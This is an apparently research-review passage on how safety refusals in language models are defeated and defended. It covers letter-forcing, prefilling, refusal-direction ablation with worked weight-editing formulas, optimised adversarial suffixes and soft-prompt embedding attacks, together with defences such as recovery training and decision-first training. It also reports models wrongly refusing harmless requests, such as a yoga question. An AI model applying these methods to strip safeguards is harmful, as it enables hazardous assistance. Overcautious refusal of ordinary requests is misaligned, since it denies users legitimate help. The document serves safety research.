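A user can sometimes keep a refusal from starting without writing any of the model's answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both with its four options and as an open question without them. Both models refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. They picked the right option about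 as often on questions they had refused in open form as on those they hadn't.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the prompt. Llama's refusals nearly always began with "I", so they measured refusal by the probability of that token. On questions that the model usually refused, the probability was about 0.5 when the prompt presented the options without restricting the form of the answer. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. It made no difference whether the instruction was in the developer's part of the prompt or the user's. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly.

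A refusal needs the first token, but the instruction reserves it for a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that the probability of a refusal grew gradually from layer to layer when the question was open. When it was multiple-choice, the models settled on a letter within a few middle layers, and the refusal never built up.

The researchers tested this explanation by switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. (Attention heads are the units that make up each attention step.) In Llama, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off randomly chosen heads changed little. So these heads do suppress the refusal, but switching them off restored only a small part of it. In Qwen3-8B, the refusal did not return, so the causal evidence comes from one small model.

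A single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question gives an attacker little help. A high score on a test made of such questions shows that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not whether it would refuse to share that knowledge in an ordinary conversation.

### Making refusals deeper

Since the weakness lies in the first tokens, one defence is to have the program that runs the model write the first token itself. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability in Large Language Models*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and found that every refusal began with the same token, and 96% with the same three words. Their defence starts every answer, including answers to harmless requests, with the token that usually begins the model's refusals. They use only one token because forcing a longer refusal phrase would spoil ordinary answers.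 They report that, in tests on four models against eight kinds of jailbreak, the defence greatly reduced harmful output with little loss of usefulness.

This is prefilling by the defender. It can help a provider that controls the program, but someone running the weights can leave the step out.

Qi and colleagues instead proposed training the model on examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This directly lowers the follow-through probability by teaching the model to refuse after a harmful opening. After this training, the chat model and the pretrained model differed at later positions too in the KL measurements. The researchers found that the training often made models more robust against prefilling, repeated sampling and optimised suffixes, which are strings added to a prompt to make a willing opening likely.

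Recovery training helps a model refuse later in an answer, but it has two weaknesses against prefilling. A model that refuses after a page has already revealed the harmful content on that page, as happened when the reasoning models refused only in their final answers. Training can also cover only some openings and lengths, and an attacker can try others. Struppek and colleagues add that an attacker could intervene again after a late refusal, though they did not test this.

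A different approach is to have the model decide whether to refuse before it begins its reply. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, train a model to write a brief assessment of what the user really wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In the simpler version of the method, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation, so no judge has to rate the reply. The researchers designed the method for attacks spread over several turns, in which each message looks harmless and the user's aim becomes clear only gradually.

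Against such attacks, the average share of safe replies over five sets of conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Attacks written by people remained the hardest to resist, with safe replies at 58.5% for Llama and 75.2% for Qwen. The models also refused more harmless requests. On one set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%.

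The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models has a different pattern from the one Qi and colleagues found. It is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades as the model writes its reply. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the method removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates. But the divergence still fades after the decision, and training without the explicit decision did the most damage of any change in their ablation, leaving the model less safe than the original against human-written attacks. Much of the protection has therefore moved to the decision.

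They tested how far it had moved by writing the decision themselves for 104 harmful requests. When they wrote a decision to refuse, even the untrained models refused every time. When they wrote a decision to comply, the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained models stayed much safer. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision, which is a gain in depth.

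In a harder test, Ma and colleagues again forced a decision to refuse, then prefilled the first tokens of a harmful reply after it. A handful of tokens removed most of the protection in the untrained models, which suggests that shallow refusal persists in models newer than the ones Qi and colleagues studied. The trained Llama model remained safe for longer, then became gradually less safe as the prefill grew. The trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version, and the difference disappeared with longer prefills. Ma and colleagues conclude that the protection "does not survive an adversary who can write arbitrarily far" into the model's turn. They consider such an attacker outside the scope of their method, which assumes that users control only their own messages.

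So the method mostly moves the weak point, though on one of the two models it also adds some depth. The move helps a provider that lets users write only their own messages, because users can no longer reach the weak point directly. But someone who holds the weights can write in the new position as easily as in the old one. The successful imitation of gpt-oss-120b's safety check is an example on a much larger model, although OpenAI trained that model differently and the two studies used different requests.

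### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling

A provider can also stop accepting prefilled answers. Anthropic had offered prefilling to developers as a way to steer Claude's responses. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, announced that developers could no longer supply an incomplete answer for the model to continue. The only reason it gives is that prefilling was "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

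Claude models from 4.6 on also don't support prefilling, whether customers reach them through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an April release note from the software company Agno. Requests that include a prefill return an error. Developers had harmless uses for the feature, and the *Model Migration Guide*, written for programmers moving between versions of Claude, lists a setting that fixes the output format as the most common replacement. A required format also limits how an answer can begin, so the letter-only result gives some reason to test refusals under such settings too.

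After this change, a developer can still send Claude an invented conversation in which the model appears to have already cooperated with harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 is vulnerable to this, though less so than other models, and describes prefilling an incomplete answer as the more powerful technique. It kept the ability to prefill for its own automated safety audits and told the model that scores those audits to treat behaviour after a prefill as something real users could not exploit.

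Anthropic has since given developers less control over how an answer starts. According to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer turn off the model's reasoning or force it to call a software tool. Anthropic says both changes may break existing code and gives no safety reason for either. Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several other providers allowed prefilling, and some may still do so.

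Providers reject prefills in their own software, so the rejection doesn't affect someone who holds the weights. The model does the same computation when it continues from a 49-token prefill as when it writes the 50th token of an ordinary answer. A developer who removed an open-weight model's ability to continue from a prefill would therefore also remove its ability to write answers.

Such a person needs few resources for the attack. Struppek and colleagues say that prefilling takes minimal code, and the attacker can make 115 attempts at one request without anyone watching. The attacker still needs computing time and a second model to write the openings, and has to pick out the good answers. A defence that only makes the weights harder to retrain doesn't make prefilling any harder, because prefilling doesn't change the weights.

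## The refusal direction and how deleting it disables refusal

An attacker who uses prefilling has to repeat it for every request. Someone who holds the weights can instead change the model once so that it rarely refuses, whatever the prompt. One way to do this with little compute is refusal-direction ablation, popularly known as abliteration. It comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controlled whether a chat model refused.

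### Finding the direction

An activation marks a point in a space with one dimension for each of its entries. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and averaged each group separately. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

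The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The requests also differ in topic, length and wording, but most of these differences average out over a hundred prompts.

In an invented example, suppose activations have only three entries and average (4, 6, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third entry is 0 because its average is the same for both groups.

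A real model has a separate activation at every layer, which gives many candidate directions. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusals while barely changing the model's responses to harmless prompts. This search took about an hour for the largest models and required no further training.

### Deleting the direction from an activation

The dot product $\hat r\cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along the refusal direction. Ablation subtracts exactly that much:

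$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

If $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $x$ = (5, 5, 1), their dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 7. Subtracting $7\hat r$ = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from $x$ gives $x'$ = (0.8, −0.6, 1). $x'$ has no component along the refusal direction, since its dot product with $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 1 = 0.

Most of the vector disappears in this example because it has only three dimensions. An activation in gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 dimensions, and deleting one direction would leave the other 2,879 unchanged.

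Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction throughout the model, so that no layer could write it back. Later layers then cannot use this component to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers also added $r$ to the activations of harmless requests. In the invented example, this moves the average harmless activation from (1, 2, 1) to (4, 6, 1), the average for harmful requests.

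The two experiments together show that the model uses the direction, since deleting it stops refusals and adding it causes them. The difference between averages could not show this alone, because it might be a by-product that the model never uses.

### Making the deletion permanent

Deleting the direction while the model runs means intervening in every computation. Editing the weights once has the same effect. Each part of the model that writes to the residual stream does so by multiplying some input $t$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adding the result. The edit applies the projection to the matrix itself:

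$$W'=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}W$$

This applies the calculation above to each column of $W$, so a column (5, 5, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6, 1). The product $W't$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $W'$. None of these columns has a component along $\hat r$, so the product has none either.

Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent. Suppose the stream has no component along $\hat r$ before a given step, so that $\hat r\cdot x=0$. Deleting the direction after the step then gives

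$$(x+Wt)-\hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}(x+Wt)=x+W't$$

which is what the edited matrix produces without any intervention. The edit also covers the matrix that turns tokens into their first vectors, so the stream starts with no component along $\hat r$ and no later step can add one. This holds for every prompt.

The edited model has the same size and structure as the original and runs in the same way. Many people have already published edited copies, and anyone can download one without knowing how the edit works. The researchers estimated that the computing needed to edit a model with 70 billion weights costs under $5. That excludes labour, but the earlier worked example included labour and still came to 20 cents per person.

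### What happened in 13 models

The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Without modification, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Deleting the refusal direction removed most of the refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

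A model that no longer refuses may still give a harmless answer. When the researchers asked an edited Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it gave essentially a recipe for a fizzing bath bomb. When they asked an edited Llama 3 70B to prove that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round.

The researchers then gave six of the edited models a standard set of 159 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the answers. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator places before the conversation.

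| Edited model | Attack success with the default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On the smaller Qwen models, the single edit worked about as well as an attack that searches for a new string of text for each request. The edit mostly failed on Llama 2 with its system prompt.

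Llama 2's default prompt instructs the model not to give harmful, unethical or dangerous answers, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Giving Llama 2's prompt to two edited Qwen models lowered their success rates only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% and from 84.3% to 78.0%. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely than Qwen does.

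So the edit doesn't remove every way a model can decline. Llama 2 could apparently still refuse when given a written instruction to do so, even without the direction that normally triggered its refusals.

Arditi and colleagues don't think the system prompt helps against someone who holds the weights. The prompt is text at the start of the model's input, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. It would offer protection if someone else controlled it, such as a company offering a service built on an edited model. Even without the system prompt, the attack failed on well over a third of the requests to the two larger Llama 2 models.

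### More than one direction

The original result showed that one direction was enough to control refusal in each model, but not that it was the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They searched using gradients instead of averaging activations. Deleting the direction should make the model answer harmful requests but leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

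They found several such directions in a model, and whole regions of them. These regions are cones, which they define as all the combinations of a few perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ with weights that are never negative:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

With two basis directions, the cone is a flat wedge between them, and with three it is a solid corner. The search is for cones in which every direction controls refusal.

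Deleting one direction can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears further on, if a later layer combines the two. The researchers therefore counted two directions as independent only if intervening on either left the other's role unchanged, and they found several refusal directions that met this stricter test.

Whether a more complicated structure is harder to attack depends on how its directions work together. If each were a backup for the others, an attacker would have to delete them all. In the cones, however, deleting any one direction is meant to be enough to disable refusal. The extra directions therefore give an attacker more choices without adding any work, and a defence that protects or hides one direction may leave the others exposed.

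The newer method, which finds the direction with gradients, also did less damage than deleting the difference between averages. Averaged over seven models, the drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, was 40% smaller. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the newer method and to 52.8 with the older one. Some of the damage in earlier work therefore came from a crude choice of direction, and a more careful attacker can avoid it.

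### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is too vague to answer or asks for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted such cases into 11 groups and computed a direction for each in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

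They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals over missing information or missing abilities.

However, the directions had much the same effect when the researchers added them. Each one increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording. One direction produced moral judgements, another reminders that the model isn't human, and another terse expressions of confusion. The researchers traced this pattern to internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject.

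Deleting directions gave less uniform results. Deleting a direction computed from safety refusals stopped most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals on other grounds. After the researchers deleted a mixed direction computed from prompts in all 11 groups, Qwen 7B stopped refusing 87.1% of the requests it had previously refused, compared with 69.5% for Llama 3 8B and 81.1% for Gemma 2 9B.

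In the same test, directions from a single group did much worse, removing from 0% to 73.5%. The direction from the core safety group removed only 1.8% in Gemma 2. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that deleting a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, so the figures for single groups call for caution.

The sample of prompts matters to an attacker because a direction computed from a narrow sample may miss some refusals, while the same kind of edit with a direction from a broad sample removes most of them. The remaining refusals may not matter much to someone who wants help with a crime if they are, for example, refusals to describe the model's childhood.

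### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for what it does, and allowed that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead. This matters because an edit that removed a model's notion of harm would do something quite different from one that removed only refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template that follows it. The tokens in between carry no information about the request, but leaving them out lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

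The researchers then looked at the cases in which a model had made a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. For each activation $h$, they computed

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of requests that the model had handled correctly. A positive score means that $h$ lies closer to the harmful requests. At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the model had answered mostly lay near the other harmful ones. At the end of the template, they lay near the harmless requests that the model had also answered. The activations reflected how harmful the request was at the earlier point, and whether the model would refuse at the later one.

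A further experiment separated the two directions causally by taking harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and adding a question asking whether the request could cause harm. An unmodified model should say no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. In this setting the two directions push the model towards opposite answers, so they can't represent the same thing.

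Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. These findings are consistent with the earlier probe result on code-writing models.

None of this makes refusals harder to delete. If anything, it explains why the edit can take little effort, since it only has to break the link between recognising a request as harmful and declining it. The separation is more useful to a provider, who can read the harmfulness signal and block a request even when the refusal has failed. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, which matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. But someone who runs the weights can leave the detector out.

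### Whether newer models resist

The studies so far mostly used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, released in 2024 or earlier. Practitioners have since reported that deleting a direction often fails on recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. The newer ones included Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Every edit had the same limited search budget and the same limit on changes to harmless answers. An automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

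After the direction was deleted, the newer releases refused between 1 point less and 37 points more often than their predecessors. With an alternative method, which optimises the weights without estimating a direction, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the increase from deleting directions in the Olmo pair was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same edit. In Gemma, the increase came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code, and the newer model refused less on the public test sets.

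In one case, the basic edit made Gemma 4 31B refuse more than before. So a single attempt can fail on a recent model, which the early results gave little reason to expect. Young warns that the study measures how much refusal remains after a fixed search, and that a more extensive search might remove more.

It isn't clear why some newer models resist the edit. Their training may have spread refusal over more directions or more parts of the network. But Young also lists explanations unrelated to safety training. Some newer designs rescale each layer's output, so part of a deleted direction gets back into the residual stream. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component. An attacker who understood the cause could adapt the edit to it.

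The evidence is mixed on how many directions an attacker needs to delete. Young cites work in which deleting several directions worked better than deleting one. Young also cites work in which one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama 3 8B and smaller ones only adjusted it. Deleting more directions also removes more of what the model can represent.

### What else the edit changes

Ablation affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In the invented example, the average harmful activation scores 7.2 along $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the average harmless one scores 2.2. Ablation sets both scores to zero, so it moves even an ordinary request's activation away from the value it had in the trained model. Refined versions of the method correct for this offset.

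Arditi and colleagues found that the edit did little damage to scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average loss was under 1%, and in most cases they could not distinguish it from noise. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad knowledge test after the edit and 79.9 before. The main exceptions were Yi 34B and Qwen 7B. Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

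On TruthfulQA, by contrast, all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower after the edit. Its questions deal with conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss. Rejecting a false premise may depend partly on the same mechanism as refusal, which the edit disables.

Other ways of making the edit can do far more harm. An earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), compared several on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The largest gain and the largest loss on GSM8K both came from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B. A simple method raised its score from 70.89 to 72.40, which is within the test's margin of error. An automated search for the best edit lowered the original score to 52.08, a loss far too large to be chance.

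The automated search also removed refusals better in some models than in others. Eight models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, and the edit had changed harmless answers more in the models that still refused more often. These counts relied on matching stock phrases, and a check with a classifier suggested that they were too high, because many answers contained a warning but went on to help. Each result also comes from a single run.

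Tests of ability can miss changes in how a model makes decisions. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave original and edited versions of two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, the same information about 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange. Each version predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next week. This was repeated for 18 weeks with five tries at each prediction, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four versions. The original models never refused the task, so there were no refusals for the edit to remove.

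The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also gave longer explanations and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by 0.008.

A rising market can't explain the difference in optimism, because both versions were tested on the same market and the gap persisted in weeks when shares fell. The edited models seemed to follow instructions as well as the originals did, except that Gemma's answers were slightly less specific. Neither the edited models nor the originals had any skill at predicting prices.

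The experiment used only one task, in Polish, with the model in a single role, and both edited models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure isn't public. Fafuła also discarded an early set of results because the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the prompt. In a less careful comparison, such a difference could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Still, the shift in optimism appeared in two unrelated models, and Fafuła had registered that prediction in advance.

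### How much margin the damage gives

In the safety margin formula, damage to the model lowers the answer quality $q$, which adds $u/q-u$ to the margin. As in the earlier example, suppose the cost of use $u$ is $10. The table estimates $q$ very roughly as the GSM8K score after the edit divided by the score before it.

| Edited model | Source | Score before | Score after | Extra cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
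| Llama 3 70B | Arditi and colleagues | 91.2 | 90.8 | $0.04 |
| Qwen 7B | Arditi and colleagues | 48.1 | 41.8 | $1.51 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, automated search | Young | 70.89 | 52.08 | $3.61 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, simpler method | Young | 70.89 | 72.40 | None |

Even the worst case adds less than $4, compared with $330 for the hosted model with a patched jailbreak in the earlier example. The damage to Yi-1.5-9B came from the choice of method, so an attacker can avoid it by trying several methods, testing the results and keeping the best copy. If someone has already posted such a copy, the next user pays nothing for the search.

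An attacker who has the weights can also keep the original model, use the edited copy only for requests that the original refuses, and send everything else, including mathematics, to the original. The damage from editing therefore matters to the attacker only if it worsens the answers to harmful requests, and general tests don't measure that.

For those requests, the closest evidence is the earlier comparison by Struppek and colleagues, in which a judge model preferred prefilled answers on one model and edited copies' answers on two others. An attacker can use whichever method works better on a given model, so the margin is at most the damage from ablation, and it may be smaller where prefilling gives better answers.

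The argument for a larger margin is that small errors add up over long tasks. As a made-up example, suppose a task takes 50 steps and the edit lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 97%. The chance of getting all 50 right then falls from about 61% to 22%. A short test would show a loss of only two points, but the attacker would need almost three times as many attempts to complete the task. None of these studies measured edited models on long harmful tasks, so this remains a possibility.

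The damage may also affect novices more than the scores suggest, because a model that is more prone to repeat falsehoods and expresses less doubt is a worse guide for someone who can't check its answers. This gives some protection against misuse by the least skilled users, but the protection is accidental, and the direction-finding method of Wollschläger and colleagues already reduces the damage.

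Weak answers from an edited model don't always count towards the margin, either. Young describes research in which deleting a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The model refused less often but was not much better at the task, because its ability was limited. It would have had that limit without any refusal training, and a more capable model would not have it.

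Developers can try to train a model so that deleting the refusal direction either fails or ruins the model. For the models that these studies edited without such training, the margin from side effects is mostly cents, and a few dollars where the edit goes badly.

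## Gradient access: optimising the input and retraining the weights

Deleting a refusal direction takes little more than recording activations and averaging them. Someone who holds the weights can also compute gradients, which developers use to train models. An attacker can use gradients to search for an input that makes the model comply, without changing the weights, or to continue training the model until it complies without any special input. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do this retraining indirectly.

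### What an attacker learns from a gradient

Both uses start from a loss, a quantity the attacker wants to make as small as possible. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, took a target text $y$ and used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes it after the prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

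The loss is close to 0 when the model is almost certain to write the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. A complete harmful answer makes a poor target because any request has many possible answers and the attack would fit only one. A single agreeable word is also a poor target because the model could agree and then write something harmless. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, and left the model to write the rest. This exploits the same weakness as prefilling, but the model writes the opening itself, so the attacker doesn't need to write in the model's turn.

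An attacker with token probabilities can calculate this loss, but only for text they have already tried. If they want to improve a ten-token string by replacing one token, gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary gives them about 2 million possible replacements, and testing them all takes as many queries. A single gradient computation estimates the effect of all of them and takes about as much compute as a few queries.

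The estimate treats the loss as a straight line. If $e$ is the vector for the current token and $e'$ the vector for its replacement, then

$$\mathcal{L}(e')\approx \mathcal{L}(e)+\nabla\mathcal{L}(e)\cdot(e'-e)$$

This is accurate when $e'$ is close to $e$ and can be badly wrong when it is not.

### Optimising a string of text

Because the estimate is unreliable, Zou and colleagues used the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then ran the model to measure the true loss for a sample of them. They looked for a single suffix, a string added after the request, that worked for many requests. One suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B and 84 of 100 to Llama 2 7B. An older gradient-based method, which considered replacements at only one position at a time, succeeded on 35 of 100 for Llama 2. Both methods used the same information, so the difference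 came from how well they searched.

Later tests under standard conditions gave lower figures. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, with the same requests, answer length and judge throughout. The judge counted an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if it did it badly, because the researchers wanted to measure refusal separately from ability. Arditi and colleagues list results from this test for several models, all with their default system prompts:

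| Model | Plain request | Request rewritten by another model | Suffix optimised for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 58.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 51.5% | 83.5% |

The attack in the third column needs only black-box access and uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The gradient-based suffix attack did better on every model. But the choice of target model mattered more than access to gradients, since the black-box attack did better on either Qwen model than the gradient attack did on any Llama 2 model.

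On Llama 2, an attacker who had all the weights but could change only the text still failed on roughly two thirds of the requests. Deleting the refusal direction needs no gradients, and it did better than the text-only attack on these models when the system prompt was left out. The suffix tests kept the system prompt, but anyone with the weights can remove it. The decisive advantage therefore seems to be the freedom to change everything, and gradients are one of several ways to use that freedom.

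Suffixes are also slow to optimise. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce one for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, separate suffixes for 159 requests would take 53 hours. A single suffix for all requests takes less computation per request, but it succeeded on only 20.0% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 5.5% to Llama 2 70B.

Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and resistance to attack within six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion weights, so the lower rate for the largest Llama 2 model doesn't mean that size protects models in general. Resistance differed greatly between families, which they attribute to training data and methods. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all of them.

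HarmBench also showed that a developer can train a model to resist this kind of search. During training, which took 16 hours on eight processors, the researchers kept re-optimising suffixes against the current version of the model and taught it to refuse anyway. Suffixes then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, and the search could no longer bring the loss down. The training helped less against attacks that didn't resemble the suffixes, and the model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation, against 6.5 for a similar model. So refusals can withstand some attackers who have gradients, if those attackers change only the text.

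In 2023, an attacker could also use an open model's gradients to attack a hosted one. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models, then tried them on hosted models whose weights they had never seen. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The hosted models they tested are now several generations old, and newer ones have gained many of the external safeguards that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6.

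### Why vectors are easier to optimise than text

Searching for a suffix is difficult because text can change only in jumps. In an invented model, one number represents each token and the loss at position $e$ is $(e-3)^2$. The vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 1 and 10, and the attacker starts at 0, where the loss is 9. The slope there is −6, so by a straight-line estimate, moving to 10 would lower the loss by 60, but it actually raises the loss to 49. Moving to 1 lowers it to 4, the lowest loss of any token. If the attacker could choose any number, small steps down the slope would lead to 3, where the loss is 0.

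A real suffix has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary allows about $10^{53}$ different strings of ten tokens, and most of them are too far apart for the gradient to be much help in comparing them.

Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can avoid this. The attacker can skip the model's first step, which turns tokens into vectors called embeddings, and feed in vectors that match no token at all. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, did this by adding a few free vectors after the request and repeatedly adjusting them:

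$$e_{\text{new}}=e-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e\mathcal{L}\big)$$

Each entry of the vector moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. Small steps keep the linear estimate of the loss accurate. In gpt-oss-120b, a single free vector would give the attacker 2,880 numbers to adjust, instead of one choice from a list of tokens.

When the free vectors were optimised separately for each request, the attack produced the target opening after nine adjustments on average. Schwinn and colleagues report that this is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches for text. The attack got past refusals on 100% of requests to three of the four models, and on at least 99.4% to the fourth. These rates count a request as a success if any answer generated during the optimisation contained no stock refusal phrases. When only the first answer containing the target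 opening was counted, the rate on Llama 2, the most resistant model, was 68.5%.

They also optimised one set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on the rest of their collection. The vectors succeeded on 93.6% of the new requests, compared with 88.8% for a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to comply. Optimising the vectors took a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did and required no examples of harmful answers. But these rates also come from phrase matching, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct. A separate classifier did find significantly more toxic text in the answers of three of the models.

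The same attack can recover knowledge that a developer tried to remove after pretraining. Schwinn and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books, and the altered model answered 3.6%. With optimised vectors, the altered model gave the correct answer at least once for 30.9% of the questions. However, randomly sampling 100 answers to each question without optimisation produced at least one correct answer for 27.8%, so much of the recovery may have come from repeated attempts.

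Users of a hosted model can't mount this attack through ordinary access, because they send text and the provider's software converts it into vectors. Someone with the weights can use the attack to get compliance without altering the model, but has to keep supplying the vectors.

### Retraining the weights

Fine-tuning lowers the same loss by changing the weights $\theta$ instead of the input. Given $n$ requests $x_j$ with example answers $y_j$, each training step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ along

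$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x_j)$$

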